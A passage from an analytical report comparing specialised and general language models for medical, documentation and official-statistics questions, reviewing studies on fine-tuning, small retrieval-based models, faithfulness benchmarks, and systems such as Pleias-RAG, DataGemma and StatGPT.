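*MEDITRON-70B* (2023) describes a cheaper approach. The developers continued the pretraining of Meta's open model Llama 2 on selected papers and abstracts from the PubMed database and on internationally recognised medical guidelines. They released versions with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters. The larger scored 70.2% on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. On the medical tests they used, it beat GPT-3.5 and came within 5% of GPT-4.

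According to EPFL, Meditron can run on a smartphone in places with little or no internet access. A phone might hold the 7-billion-parameter version, but the 70.2% score was achieved by the 70-billion version. Meditron's developers wrote that the size of existing open medical models, at most 13 billion parameters, "restricts their abilities", and they offered the 70-billion version as the remedy.

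General models small enough for a phone soon came close to Meditron. *Small Language Models for Emergency Departments Decision Support* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Microsoft's Phi-3-small, a general model with no more than 8 billion parameters, got 63.9% on MedQA. That is within seven points of Meditron, for a model about a tenth of the size with no medical specialisation. The two results come from different test set-ups, though, and MedQA has been public for years, so some of its questions may have been in newer models' training text.

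An exam score is also poor evidence of whether a model fabricates answers, since MedQA gives no credit for declining to answer. Meditron's developers invited medical professionals around the world to ask it difficult questions in real clinical settings, which would be a better test. EPFL's article presents the volunteers' participation as a sign of the model's value but reports no results.

### What fine-tuning teaches

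Few organisations can afford Bloomberg's approach, or even Meditron's. A typical company would fine-tune a small open model on a modest set of questions and answers about its own products. S. Porwal and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, changing 1.16% of its parameters, on 1,260 question-and-answer pairs about Lamini, a software library so new that it was probably absent from the model's original training data.

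GPT-4 marked about 82% of the model's answers to held-out questions as correct, but those questions closely resembled the training ones. Nearly half of the correct answers included details that nobody had asked for, and the model's answers were almost twice as long as the reference answers. One incorrect answer was that Lamini could process audio and video, when according to the reference answer it wasn't designed for video.

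To find out whether the model had learned anything about Lamini itself, the researchers picked 39 functions and parameters (for simplicity, "functions") from the training data. The names of 23 gave away their purpose, such as `cancel_job`, and those of the other 16 did not, such as `test_cache`. Each function had to pass one test to reach the next:

| Test | Self-explanatory names | Uncommon names |
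|---|---|---|
| Functions at the start | 23 | 16 |
| Model describes what the function does | 20 pass | 3 pass |
| Model names the function, given its purpose | 9 pass | 0 pass |
| Model picks the function from a list of similar names | 1 passes | none left |
| Model recognises a similar function in other software | 0 pass | none left |

The model had learned the style of Lamini's documentation but little of its content. It could describe functions with self-explanatory names, but that takes little knowledge of Lamini. In the third test, it chose the right name from five options in one of nine questions, while random guessing would have got about two right.

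Two of the study's headline figures rest on very few examples. The 0% for recalling functions with uncommon names is based on the three that reached that test, though the failure of the other 13 at the description stage supports the same conclusion. The 0% for advanced reasoning is based on a single function, `filter_fn`. The model agreed that `filter_fn` and a function in another company's software were both used for filtering data, then said they had no similarities. This is a contradiction, but one example isn't enough to establish a rate. The researchers also tested only one small model from 2023, and acknowledge that a larger model might do better and that 1,260 examples may be too few. They did not test the same model with the documentation in its input, which is the comparison a company would most want to see.

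### Medical models against their general relatives

The fairest way to measure what specialised training adds is to compare a specialised model with the general model it came from. *CareMedEval dataset* (Bonzi, Guiggi and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison using 534 questions from French medical exams, which ask students to judge the methods, statistics and limitations of 37 scientific papers. Each model received the full text of the paper, so the test mainly measured reading and reasoning rather than recall. An answer counted as correct only if it included every correct option and no wrong one. Wang and colleagues' tests for emergency departments include a similar comparison on MedQA.

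| Test | General model | Score | Medical version | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French exams | Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters) | 27% | MedGemma | 28% |
| French exams | Qwen3 (8 billion) | 19% | II-Medical-8B | 13% |
| French exams | Qwen2.5 (3 billion) | 10% | Medical-reasoning version | 11% |
| MedQA | Llama 3 (8 billion) | 59.7% | Medical-Llama-3-8B | 57.2% |

The only statistically significant difference in the French exam results was the six-point lead of Qwen3, the general model, over II-Medical-8B. Letting Qwen3 write out its reasoning before answering raised its score from 19% to 35%, a far larger gain than medical training gave any model in the table. The samples are small, and the French test left out the papers' figures, but nothing here suggests that medical training makes a model better at reading a medical document it is given.

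Wang and colleagues go further and conclude that general small models beat medical ones across the board. Their wider comparison is weak, however, because several of the eight medical models were built to summarise or simplify text, and one to pick out medical terms in Chinese. As would be expected, these models did badly on exam questions.

*LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test built from 2,756 real cases from online medical communities in English and Chinese, each with a reply from a verified physician. The researchers turned each reply into a checklist that adds points for the right advice and deducts them for harmful or contradictory statements, then scored 38 models on the share of points earned. They add new cases every week so that models can't have seen the latest ones in training.

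GPT-5.2, a general model, came first with 39.2%, while the best medical model, Baichuan-M3, got 25.6%. Baichuan-M3 still beat Gemini 3 Pro (18.3%) and most of the other general models, so Yan and colleagues' ranking only partly supports their claim that general models consistently outperform medical ones. Baichuan-M3 has 235 billion parameters, so its result does not support the case for small models.

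The scores depend on automated marking. A model with 4 billion parameters wrote the checklists and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 applied them, which could favour OpenAI's own models. Two physicians who reviewed 50 cases approved more than 90% of the checklist items, but their overall scores for the models' answers correlated only moderately with the automated ones (0.54).

All the models tended to do worse in less common specialties such as dentistry, paediatric surgery and allergy, which Yan and colleagues attributed to thinner coverage in the training text. The most common failure in the leading models' worst answers, at 35% to 48%, was ignoring details of the particular patient, such as another illness or a reason to avoid a drug. Missing knowledge and made-up information were seldom the main problem. Vetted training text doesn't directly address the failure to consider patient details.

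### What curated training does buy

Curated training teaches a model a field's vocabulary. Bloomberg's researchers gave models news texts and asked for the stock-market codes of the companies mentioned, such as INTC for Intel. BloombergGPT averaged 64.8 out of 100 on this task, compared with 58.8 for OPT and 45.4 for BLOOM. A hospital could reasonably hope that a model trained on its records would also learn local abbreviations.

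Training on curated text also teaches format. Galactica learned where a citation belongs and how to write one, and Porwal's model learned to answer in the style of Lamini's documentation. Both could produce wrong content in the right form, which readers may find harder to catch than an answer that looks wrong. Curated text can also improve tone. On a test of 1,508 sentence pairs, Galactica preferred the more stereotyped sentence 60.5% of the time, compared with 67.2% for GPT-3 and 69.5% for OPT. An unbiased model would score 50%.

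The strongest evidence for efficiency comes from Galactica, in 2022. Besides its results on equations, the 30-billion-parameter version beat Google's PaLM, a general model 18 times larger, on a set of competition-style mathematics problems. The newer evidence is weaker. MedGemma, which has 27 billion parameters, scored 5.9%, close to the 6.4% of the general model Gemini 2.5 Flash. Yan and colleagues cite this as a sign that specialised tuning lets a modest-sized model match a larger one, but both scores are among the lowest in the test, and Qwen3-14B, a general model with about half as many parameters as MedGemma, scored 15.4%.

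Retrieved medical texts helped the small model Qwen3-14B more than they helped GPT-5.2. When Yan and colleagues tested the models on new cases from January 2026, Qwen3-14B scored 8.7% without the texts and 15.5% with them, while GPT-5.2 went from 36.8% to 37.2%.

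## Small models that answer from retrieved documents: Pleias-RAG and its tests

A modest model that gains as much from retrieved texts as Qwen3-14B did may only need to find the right sentence in a passage and reword it, rather than memorise a field. In 2025 and 2026 several researchers tested how well small models, some with fewer than a billion parameters, can do this.

### From a shelf of guidelines to a cited answer

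*MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) describes a prototype assistant for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar, much like the narrow systems that advocates ask for. Built at EPFL, it runs offline on an Android device and answers from 87 clinical guidelines, training materials and reference texts. Its pipeline has seven steps. Legal publishers sell the same kind of pipeline with large models.

A program converts the documents to text and cuts them into 63,650 passages, splitting at headings instead of page breaks and copying the section titles onto each passage. The titles are needed because, for example, one passage says to withhold "the drug" if the patient takes fewer than 16 breaths a minute, and only its section title identifies the drug as magnesium sulfate.

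To index the documents, an embedding model turns each passage into a list of 768 numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists, so the list for "heavy bleeding after birth" should be close to the one for "postpartum haemorrhage", although the phrases share no words.

**Ranking.** The same model turns the nurse's question into a list of numbers, and the program picks the three passages whose lists are closest to it. Older search programs such as BM25 count shared words instead. In Ren's example of a ranking failure, a question about a pregnant woman with "severe nausea" brought up a treatment section, and the answer named several drugs. When the question used the medical name, "hyperemesis gravidarum", the search missed that section, though it was still in the collection, and returned a definition, a student exercise and a general passage. The answer then recommended only "an antiemetic".

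The program puts the three passages into the model's input with the question and some instructions. The input is limited to 4,096 tokens, so there is little room for more.

Gemma 4 E4B, a Google model with 4 billion parameters, writes the answer. This takes around 43 seconds on a fast tablet's main processor and longer on cheaper devices.

Every passage carries its document, page number and an identifier, so the answer can refer the nurse to page 204 of a World Health Organization manual. The citation doesn't guarantee that the page supports the sentence that cites it.

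The search always returns three passages, even for a question about tax law, so the system needs a way to decline when none of them is good enough. Ren tried filtering the passages by similarity score. The strictest cutoff kept only 11% of them, but most of those were inadequate, and it threw out about three quarters of the good ones. That leaves the model that writes the answer to decide when to decline.

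### How errors at each step combine

Suppose nurses ask such a system 1,000 questions. The percentages in this table are invented for illustration, and each applies to the questions that passed the previous step.

| Step | Success rate | Questions left |
|---|---|---|
| The collection contains the answer | 90% | 900 |
| Splitting keeps the answer in one piece | 95% | 855 |
| Ranking puts it among the top passages | 80% | 684 |
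| The model states it correctly | 90% | 616 |
| The citation points to the right passage | 95% | 585 |

No step fails more than a fifth of the time, but only 585 questions end in a correct answer with a correct citation. In 316 cases the passages given to the model don't contain the answer, and it should decline. If it declines 80% of the time, it still answers 63 of these questions, and we can assume those answers are wrong. Another 68 answers are wrong although the model had the right passage. In total, 131 of the 747 answers it gives are wrong, or about 18%.

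If the model declines only half of the time when it should, 226 of its 842 answers are wrong, or 27%. Under Kalai's 3-point penalty for errors, the first system would score 616 − 393 = 223 and the second 616 − 678 = −62, which is worse than declining everything. The multiplication is only a rough guide because the steps are not independent. A badly worded question makes both searching and answering harder.

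Ren's measurements for two of these steps are close to the invented figures. Seven search programs together found a specific, relevant passage in the collection for 89.4% of questions drawn from Kenyan clinical cases. On a separate set of 3,185 questions, the program on the device put such a passage in its top three results 70.4% of the time, and the best of the seven did so about 75% of the time.

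### Pleias-RAG: a model trained only to read sources

Gemma is a general model that Ren instructed to answer from passages. Pleias, a company in Paris, trained two much smaller models specifically for that job. Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025), in *Even Small Reasoners Should Quote Their Sources*, describe Pleias-RAG-350M and Pleias-RAG-1B, which have about 350 million and 1.2 billion parameters. Pleias had already trained both on about two trillion tokens of text that was in the public domain or under a permissive licence. What it needed next was millions of examples of questions with passages and well-cited answers, and other models wrote nearly all of these:

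1. The team picked a passage at random, and a version of Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters wrote a question that the passage could answer.
2. A keyword search through 100,000 passages found others on similar subjects, so that each question came with between one and ten passages.
3. A larger Gemma model wrote out its reasoning and a cited answer for 4,000 of the questions. The team removed the answers with invented citations.
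4. The team fine-tuned the 12-billion-parameter Gemma on those 4,000 examples, and it wrote reasoning and answers for all 3.1 million questions.

The Pleias models learned to read sources through large-scale knowledge distillation from Gemma. The source passages came mostly from government documents, old books and scientific articles, with a smaller share from websites such as Wikipedia.

Langlais and colleagues also altered some of the training examples. They removed passages at random because early models that had always seen the same number of passages sometimes invented the "missing" ones when given fewer. They shuffled the passages in half of the examples because the search usually put the best one first. In about 5% of examples they replaced the question with an unrelated one, to teach the model to decline, and in another 10% they translated either the question or some of the passages.

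The finished models follow a fixed sequence. They first identify the language and work out what the user wants. They label the question as answerable, trivial, in need of rewording or unclear. Next they rate the retrieved passages on a scale from "extensive" (enough for a detailed answer) to "infeasible", which leads to a refusal. They then write a draft, followed by an answer in which each reference contains a short quotation from the source. For trivial questions, they skip the source assessment and the draft. The team suspects this restating helps a small model keep its attention on the task, but did not test the idea separately.

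A quotation makes an answer easier to check, but a model can still put a false statement beside it. One example in the paper asks for the 2011 population of the village at the end of the A5117, a road in Cheshire. The 350M model found the village, Helsby, and quoted its population of 4,972, but in the same sentence it wrote that Helsby had 5,117 people, mistaking the road's number for the population. An Italian example asks who first recorded the song that replaced "If You've Got Trouble" in a Beatles film. The model answered "Lennon-McCartney" and attached a quotation saying that Buck Owens and the Buckaroos had recorded it first. Langlais and colleagues present both answers as successes on questions that two larger models failed.

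### What the Pleias benchmarks measured

The team used three public sets of questions: HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. All three require combining facts from at least two Wikipedia passages, given among ten or twenty that are mostly irrelevant. The team compared Pleias-RAG with general open models of at most 8 billion parameters: Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, SmolLM2 and Gemma 3 4B.

The Pleias models came first on 2WikiMultiHopQA, the easiest set, and roughly matched rivals with 4 to 8 billion parameters on HotpotQA. They did worse on MuSiQue, though still well for their size. Of 864 questions that both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B got wrong, the 350M model answered 407 at least partly. When the team translated HotpotQA into French, Italian, German and Spanish, the Pleias models' scores barely fell, while the other models' scores fell by 10% to 35%.

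These are impressive results for a model that can run on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer the size of a bank card. Pleias says that field workers who help victims of sexual violence in Ukraine and the Democratic Republic of Congo use its models on such computers as legal assistants. The tests were fairly easy, however. Langlais and colleagues acknowledge that the irrelevant passages were often about a different subject, whereas a real search returns passages on nearly the right one. Gemma 3 12B marked the answers, and a version of the same model had written the training answers, so the marking could favour models trained to write like Gemma. The comparison included no frontier model, so a hospital can't use it to judge how much quality it would lose by choosing a small model instead.

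The published scores also don't show how often the models decline to answer when they should. An informal test suggested a weakness here. The model was given passages about the chess player Magnus Carlsen that never mentioned his wife, and was asked who she was. It tended to recount his life instead of saying that the sources didn't identify her.

### B1ade-1B and citations nobody asked for

Amazon researchers Subramanian, Gungor and Elango (2026) used a cheaper kind of training in *Models for minimalist RAG*. They started with Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, which has a billion parameters, and had it write four answers to each training question. They then trained it to make the answers that shared more wording with the reference answer more probable. This took about 12 hours on a single graphics processor. The resulting model, B1ade-1B, referred to its passages in 42.4% of its responses, compared with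 36.9% in the training data, although the training didn't directly reward citation.

Subramanian and colleagues call this "emergent attribution", but most of these references were vague. Only 2.8% of the responses cited a particular passage, and only 38.8% of the direct quotations were accurate. The researchers also concede that the original Llama model may already have had this tendency.

Claude Sonnet 4 scored complete RAG answers from 0 to 1, and the untrained Llama averaged 0.684 to B1ade's 0.654. Training raised faithfulness to the sources from 0.639 to 0.681 but lowered correctness from 0.636 to 0.541. Qwen's 1.5-billion-parameter model, without special training, matched B1ade's faithfulness (0.680) and scored much higher on correctness (0.679). B1ade's average fell to 0.466 when it received ten passages instead of five, so a model this small may not benefit from the usual remedy for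 a weak search program, which is to supply more passages.

### Pandey's test of whether small models read the passage

*Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (Pandey, 2026) tested general models that had received no training for RAG. The main experiment used SmolLM2 (360 million parameters) and Qwen2.5 (1.5, 3 and 7 billion), and a smaller check used Llama 3.1 (8 billion). The questions came from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. Each model answered under four conditions: with no passages, with passages from a keyword search, with passages from an embedding search, and with an "oracle" passage that always contained the words of the answer.

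Pandey scored answers by exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if it is identical to the reference answer, ignoring capitals, punctuation and articles such as "the". Pandey then split each model's questions into those it got right without any passages and those it got wrong. The table gives the percentage of exact matches for the 756 questions that had an oracle passage.

| Result without passages | Passages supplied | 360M | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
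|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Embedding search | 0 | 4.6 | 6.2 | 8.0 |
| Wrong | Oracle | 0 | 10.0 | 12.8 | 14.6 |
| Right | Embedding search | 0 | 36.0 | 46.4 | 48.8 |
| Right | Oracle | 0 | 43.0 | 54.4 | 58.4 |

The models therefore failed on 85% to 100% of the questions they couldn't answer alone, even when given a passage containing the answer. The 7-billion model also lost about half of its previously correct answers when it received search results, and 42% when it received the oracle passage. (The zeros for the 360M model in the lower half rest on only 11 questions.) Alone, the 7-billion model could answer 18.5% of the questions. Search results lowered that by about 3 percentage points, and even a perfect search would have raised it by only about 4.

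Pandey classified 2,588 failures in which the model had been given the oracle passage. Depending on the model, 61% to 100% of the outputs had no meaningful overlap with the passage, which Pandey interprets as the model ignoring it. When asked which country Jutland is in, the 3-billion model replied that Jutland is a large body of water. The 7-billion model refused to answer in 24% of its failures. Rewording the instructions did not help. The 3-billion model scored 12.0% when told to use the passages and 12.5% when told to use them only if they helped, compared with 19.5% without passages. Llama 3.1 also scored lower with search results (17.5% at best) than without them (24.0%), though Pandey did not give it the oracle passages.

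### Why Pandey and Pleias can both be right

The scoring method explains a small part of the gap. Exact-match scoring counts "The capital of Australia is Canberra, which was selected as the capital in 1908" as wrong because the reference answer is just "Canberra". Accepting such answers raises the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 14.6% to about 21%. Pleias's tests used a language model to grade answers, which can accept correct answers that are worded differently from the reference.

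The oracle passages probably explain much more. Pandey's collection was a random 2% of English Wikipedia, and any passage that contained the words of the answer could serve as the oracle. Such a passage existed for three quarters of the questions. A sample that small is very unlikely to answer so many, so a good number of these passages must have mentioned "Denmark" or "1889" in an unrelated context. A model that replied that the passage didn't answer the question may have been right, but the scoring counts that reply as a failure. Pandey acknowledges that some mentions may be incidental, and reports that dropping the worst-matching 15% of passages changed no score by more than a point. That check would not help much if most of the passages had this problem.

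A later experiment supports this reading. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) tested three models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters on questions from the same two sets, using the Wikipedia passages that the sets list as evidence. One of the models was Qwen2.5-7B, which Pandey had also tested. The models had to put the answer in a separate field, so extra words did not count against them. They answered 92% of the questions, and 57% of their answers were exact matches, so they got about half of all the questions right. Pandey's 7-billion-parameter model got about 23% right with the oracle passages. Setiawan made the task easier by repeating the evidence until it filled all five passage slots, but the difference is too large to attribute to the model.

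Training for the task matters too, especially for the smallest models. SmolLM2-360M scored zero on questions it couldn't answer alone, while Pleias-RAG-350M, with almost the same number of parameters, rivalled models twenty times its size on HotpotQA. The two models were tested differently, but another experiment also suggests that training helps. In *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Chundru and Biswas (2026) used 21,000 pairs of faithful and fabricated answers to train a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters to prefer the faithful ones. Its fabrication rate fell from 85.5% to 37.7%, as measured by their own detector, which was trained on the same data. Even the lower rate is far too high for anyone to rely on the model.

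Pandey's finding that retrieved passages destroy correct answers does not necessarily count against a narrow system. The embedding search returned the answer in its top five passages for only 16% of the questions, and the model was instructed to answer from the passages. A tool restricted to vetted sources should stop answering from memory when the search misses the answer. *MuninAI* (2026), a paper on a system for research groups, reports the same effect in three newer models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Five retrieved passages lowered their accuracy by 18 to 31 percentage points, largely because the models concluded that the information was unavailable when the search had missed the right document. Their answers became slightly more precise, but coverage fell sharply.

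Ren's results are harder to explain away. Gemma covered 33% of the facts that doctors expected when it answered from its parameters alone, and 28% when it was also given passages from the guidelines. Replacing the search program with a much better one made almost no difference. Some of the loss may come from the measure, which rewards completeness, but a hospital would have gained traceability and lost useful advice.

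### Size and faithfulness to supplied text

An answer is faithful if the supplied text supports everything in it. Larger models are usually more faithful, but small ones vary widely. *MÖVE* (2026), a set of tests for the German public sector, reports average faithfulness scores of 0.81 for models with more than 70 billion parameters, 0.76 for those with 20 to 70 billion and 0.61 for those with up to 20 billion. Scores in that last group ranged from 0.20 for a SmolLM2 model with 1.7 billion parameters to 0.81 for Microsoft's Phi-4, which has 14 billion and matched the largest models' average.

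Part of this variation comes from the model family. *RSAT* (2026) tested small models on questions about tables, with structured references showing where each claim came from:

| Approximate size | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.847 | 0.480 |
| 3 billion | 0.946 | 0.735 |
| 7 to 8 billion | 0.977 | 0.972 |

A model that fits on a laptop can be nearly perfect at a task this well defined, but the language makes a large difference. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (2026) tested models on turning structured facts into sentences. The small ones scored 4.70 out of 5 for faithfulness with English instructions and 1.43 with instructions in Upper Sorbian, a minority language of eastern Germany. Large models still scored 4.85 in Upper Sorbian. This weakens the case for serving small language communities with small general models, although Gebru proposes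 models that those communities train themselves.

Ren's comparison is the closest to what a buyer would want, because each model received the same good passages for the same 2,989 questions on maternal and newborn health. The two models with about 4 billion parameters differed more from each other than the better one did from a model a hundred times its size:

| Model | Parameters | Answers that contradict or go beyond the passages |
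|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 4 billion | 2.6–3.6% |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 4 billion | 6.3–6.7% |
| Qwen3.5 | 397 billion | 1.0–3.7% |

The ranges reflect three sets of instructions. When given retrieved passages instead of hand-picked ones, Gemma 3n also gave 4 to 15 answers out of 312 that an automated marker judged dangerous, such as a dose of penicillin for syphilis about ten times too low. Gemma 4 gave at most one, which looked like a false alarm on review. No clinician has checked these judgments.

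The percentages in the table are also a minimum. When Ren had a second model recheck samples of 50 answers that had passed, the estimated rates rose to between 19% and 96%, with Qwen3.5's among the highest. Ren discounts these estimates because the recheck penalised long answers for medically sound details that were not in the three passages. But a nurse who believes every statement comes from a guideline would want to know about those details.

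Large models are not reliably faithful to their sources either. In *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a Google benchmark, the top-ranked Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0% on answering from supplied documents. Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software, ranks models by how often their summaries of an article include things the article does not support, and has moved to harder articles to challenge models like GPT-5. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) discusses that ranking and presents another, FaithJudge, which uses a language model and annotated examples to grade summaries. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists fabrication rates of 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 15.9% for GPT-4o, 17.0% for Mistral Small with 24 billion parameters and 20.7% for a Qwen model with 72 billion. Model size is a poor predictor of fabrication within that list, but the list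 includes no model under 10 billion parameters.

Small models suffer more than larger ones when the search selects poor passages. *Do We Need Bigger Models for Science?* (2026) found that small models came close to larger ones on questions about scientific papers when the search suited the task, but that long or partly irrelevant input hurt them disproportionately. In *Healthier LLMs* (2026), which used public health guidance, even the best model's free-form answers passed the faithfulness check only 64% of the time. Many of the failed answers added guidance the question didn't call for, and they became more common when the most relevant passage appeared lower in the list.

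### When the passages are missing or wrong

Setiawan mainly tested whether small models decline to answer when they should. Each question came with good passages, with passages that lacked the answer, and, where possible, with a passage in which a program had replaced the answer with a plausible wrong one. For example, the program changed the singer Tami Lynn's name to Anne Archer in a passage about her. One instruction to the models was to decline if the passages did not contain enough information.

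With that instruction, the models answered at most 1% of the questions whose passages lacked the answer. This is better than research on stronger models would suggest. Setiawan cites a study by Joren and colleagues in which strong models often fabricated an answer when the passages were insufficient, and another in which models given several documents were right less than half of the time about whether to refuse. However, Setiawan's passages contained no trace of the answer, which may make them easier to recognize as insufficient than passages that contain part of it.

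The instruction also made the models answer fewer questions when they had good passages. The share they answered fell from 92% to 79%, and nearly half of the lost answers had been correct.

The instruction failed on the doctored passages. The models answered 42% of these questions, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted error. This was predictable, because the instruction has the models check whether the passages contain an answer, and the doctored passages do. Setiawan then had each model answer again without passages and decline if the two answers disagreed. This cut the rate to 13%, but the models now declined half of the questions they had answered correctly from good passages.

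For retrieval, a curated collection has an advantage over the open web. Dai, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *After Retrieval, Before Generation*, cite a study in which 34% of the pages that Google returned for Natural Questions were irrelevant to the answer. They argue that a model should follow its memory or the retrieved text, whichever is reliable, and decline to answer if neither is. A small model has memorized little that it could check a passage against, so a narrow system built on one has to rely on its collection.

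Even good document collections contain contradictions. Ren traced 16 apparent model errors to guidelines that contradicted themselves or each other. A small model will repeat whichever version the search returns and cite it correctly, so someone has to find the contradictions before nurses use the system.

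## Questions to official statistics: DataGemma and StatGPT

Statistical offices already have the kind of database that advocates of narrow systems want other fields to build. Their staff compile each figure under written rules, revise it when better information arrives, and store it in a table where a formal query can retrieve it. A language model only has to identify the figure the user wants, not generate it, but this is harder than it sounds.

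### How chatbots do on official figures

Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *StatGPT* that general chatbots are dangerous because their wrong figures look "reasonable". The team, from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), asked ChatGPT for a table of economic growth in the G7 countries from 2018 to 2025, taken from the latest *World Economic Outlook*, an IMF publication. According to the economics blog Conversable Economist, in *StatGPT the dangers of asking AI about statistics* (2026), they entered the request ten times in one conversation, ten times in separate conversations, and five times in a conversation to which they had uploaded the publication. ChatGPT was right 34%, 17% and 14% of the time, respectively.

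Scoring ten whole attempts would give only multiples of 10%, so these percentages are presumably shares of individual figures, of which each table needed 56. Five attempts are too few to show that uploading the source made things worse, but even with it, ChatGPT didn't reliably find the right cell.

*Why the official statistics community needs StatGPT* (Tebrake, 2025) describes a chatbot that put a country's government debt at 117.1% of GDP. The IMF's figures were 123.256% for gross debt and 97.594% for net debt, so the answer was wrong on either definition, though nobody would notice without checking. Tebrake's "biggest fear" is that people will ignore the disclaimers because the results look plausible.

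Results vary a lot between products. The Market Research Society's *Inaccuracies of Generative AI based Search tools for extracting data* (2025) compared several tools' answers on four quarters of GDP growth with figures from the UK statistics office. Google's Gemini got all four right. Microsoft's Copilot got all four wrong, then all four right when the testers repeated the prompt. Perplexity gave a different answer every time, and Claude found the right sources but gave no figures. One question isn't enough to rank the products, but Copilot's two answers show that one successful try is poor evidence of reliability.

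The OECD's *Protecting data quality in the AI era of official statistics* (2026) points out that AI systems also have no built-in way of knowing that a publisher has corrected or withdrawn a source. It cites a study in which ChatGPT assessed 217 retracted research papers thirty times each and never mentioned a retraction. Chatbots could likewise use a discontinued statistical series without mentioning that it was discontinued. A program that queries a statistical office's live database gets the revised figure, provided it queries the right series.

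### Data Commons and DataGemma

Data Commons is a Google project that collects public statistics from the United Nations, census bureaus, health ministries and other bodies, and converts them to a common vocabulary. In 2024 it held more than 250 billion data points, with far better coverage of the United States than of other countries. That September Google released DataGemma, a pair of models fine-tuned to use Data Commons. *Knowing When to Ask* (Radhakrishnan, Chen et al., 2024) describes two methods for connecting language models to this data.

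In the first, retrieval interleaved generation (RIG), the model adds a short question in plain English beside each statistic as it writes its answer. If a user asks whether the world's use of renewable energy has grown, one such question might be what share of the world's energy came from renewables in 2021. A second program splits that question into a statistic, a place and a type of request, such as a ranking or a comparison, and matches them to codes in Data Commons. It then fetches the official value and shows it next to the model's own number, with the source.

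The model learned to do this from only about 400 examples. To make these, Google's larger Gemini 1.5 Pro inserted the questions into existing answers, and the team corrected them by hand. Radhakrishnan and colleagues chose plain English over SQL partly because Data Commons has millions of variables, more than a model could memorise codes for.

The second method is a form of RAG. A fine-tuned Gemma model breaks the user's question into simpler ones of the form "What is this statistic in this place?", and Data Commons returns a table for each. Gemini 1.5 Pro then writes the answer from the tables. The tables averaged 38,000 tokens per question and reached 348,000, far more than a model small enough to run on a phone could take in.

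The researchers tried both methods on 101 questions they had written themselves. The table shows the share of statistics that were correct.

| Method | Fine-tuned model | Without Data Commons | With Data Commons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask while writing (RIG) | Gemma, 7 billion parameters | 4.9% | 57.7% |
| Ask while writing (RIG) | Gemma, 27 billion | 16.7% | 58.8% |
| Fetch tables first (RAG) | Gemma, 9 billion | 39% | 98.6% |
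| Fetch tables first (RAG) | Gemma, 27 billion | 39% | 98.9% |

The two methods' scores measure different things. For RIG, evaluators checked whether the figure was true. For RAG, they checked whether Gemini had copied it correctly from the table, so a correct copy from an unsuitable table would still count. Gemini's 39% score without any tables is based on only 28 statistics. Gemini also made more mistakes when drawing conclusions from the tables than when copying from them. Between 24% and 28% of its conclusions were wrong or unsupported. For example, it treated a median age of 35 as evidence of many young professionals and families.

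RIG's 58% is low for a system that takes its numbers from official sources. Between 21% and 27% of the figures that Data Commons returned were genuine but wrong for the question, because its search had picked a related statistic, often when it had no data for the right one. Radhakrishnan and colleagues write that a model which only translates questions raises "no fears of hallucinations", but that does not prevent these search errors. PRECISE, the 2003 program that accepted only questions it could fully match to its database, would have declined to answer.

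Coverage was poor too. The paper reports that Data Commons answered only 23% to 24% of the questions that the RIG models wrote, but the paper's counts, 366 figures for 793 questions and 114 for 407, work out at 46% and 28%. Of the 101 user questions in the RAG test, 96 concerned public statistics, yet only 24 to 29 got an answer that used Data Commons figures. Missing data explained about 40% of the failures. In another 31% to 40%, the fine-tuned model had asked incomplete or wrong questions.

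The RIG results offer some support for small models. The 7-billion-parameter model's own figures were right far less often than the 27-billion-parameter model's, but the figures the two models obtained from Data Commons were right equally often. This suggests that a small model may be nearly as good as a larger one at querying a database for facts. The RAG results don't offer the same support, because that method relied on a large model for the final answer.

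Google has since moved towards connecting Data Commons to any model. *Introducing the Data Commons Model Context Protocol (MCP) Server* (Shah, 2025) announced a service based on a common standard for linking AI agents to outside tools. Without fine-tuning, an agent can use it to compare life expectancy across several countries or write a report on income and diabetes in US counties. The ONE Campaign, a development charity, used it to build a search tool for data on health financing. In February 2026, Google began hosting the service itself, free of charge (Moscoe, 2026, *Access public data insights faster*). The announcements don't mention DataGemma or give error rates, but the service serves the same purpose as DataGemma and lets developers choose the model.

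### StatGPT and the number the model never writes

The IMF's StatGPT goes further than RIG by using none of the language model's own figures. According to Tebrake's slides, its central idea is that the model writes a query and a program runs it on a structured dataset.

If a user asks how fast the US economy grew in 2024, StatGPT has to choose a dataset, here the *World Economic Outlook*, and then the country, indicator, frequency and year. In that dataset the code for annual growth in real GDP is `NGDP_RPCH`, so the request is roughly "USA, `NGDP_RPCH`, annual, 2024". A program sends this to the statistical agency's interface for automated requests, which returns the published value. Separate components handle questions about what a term means and which datasets exist.

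Tebrake and colleagues say that users get the exact published figures "every time", and Tebrake promises "no hallucinations" in the slides. Both claims hold for the number itself but don't cover the choice of series. According to the slides, a request for "some economic growth and inflation indicators" could go to about twenty data providers and could mean any of eleven indicators, including GDP, gross domestic income, consumer prices and the GDP deflator.

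The software company EPAM helped build the second version of StatGPT. According to BigDATAwire's *EPAM Unveils StatGPT 2.0 Platform with IMF, Enhancing Global Data Accessibility*, more than 100 people from statistical organisations evaluated it on eight public datasets. These evaluators were well placed to spot a wrong data series, but they also knew how to phrase a request, so journalists or students would be a harder test.

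### From a question to a query

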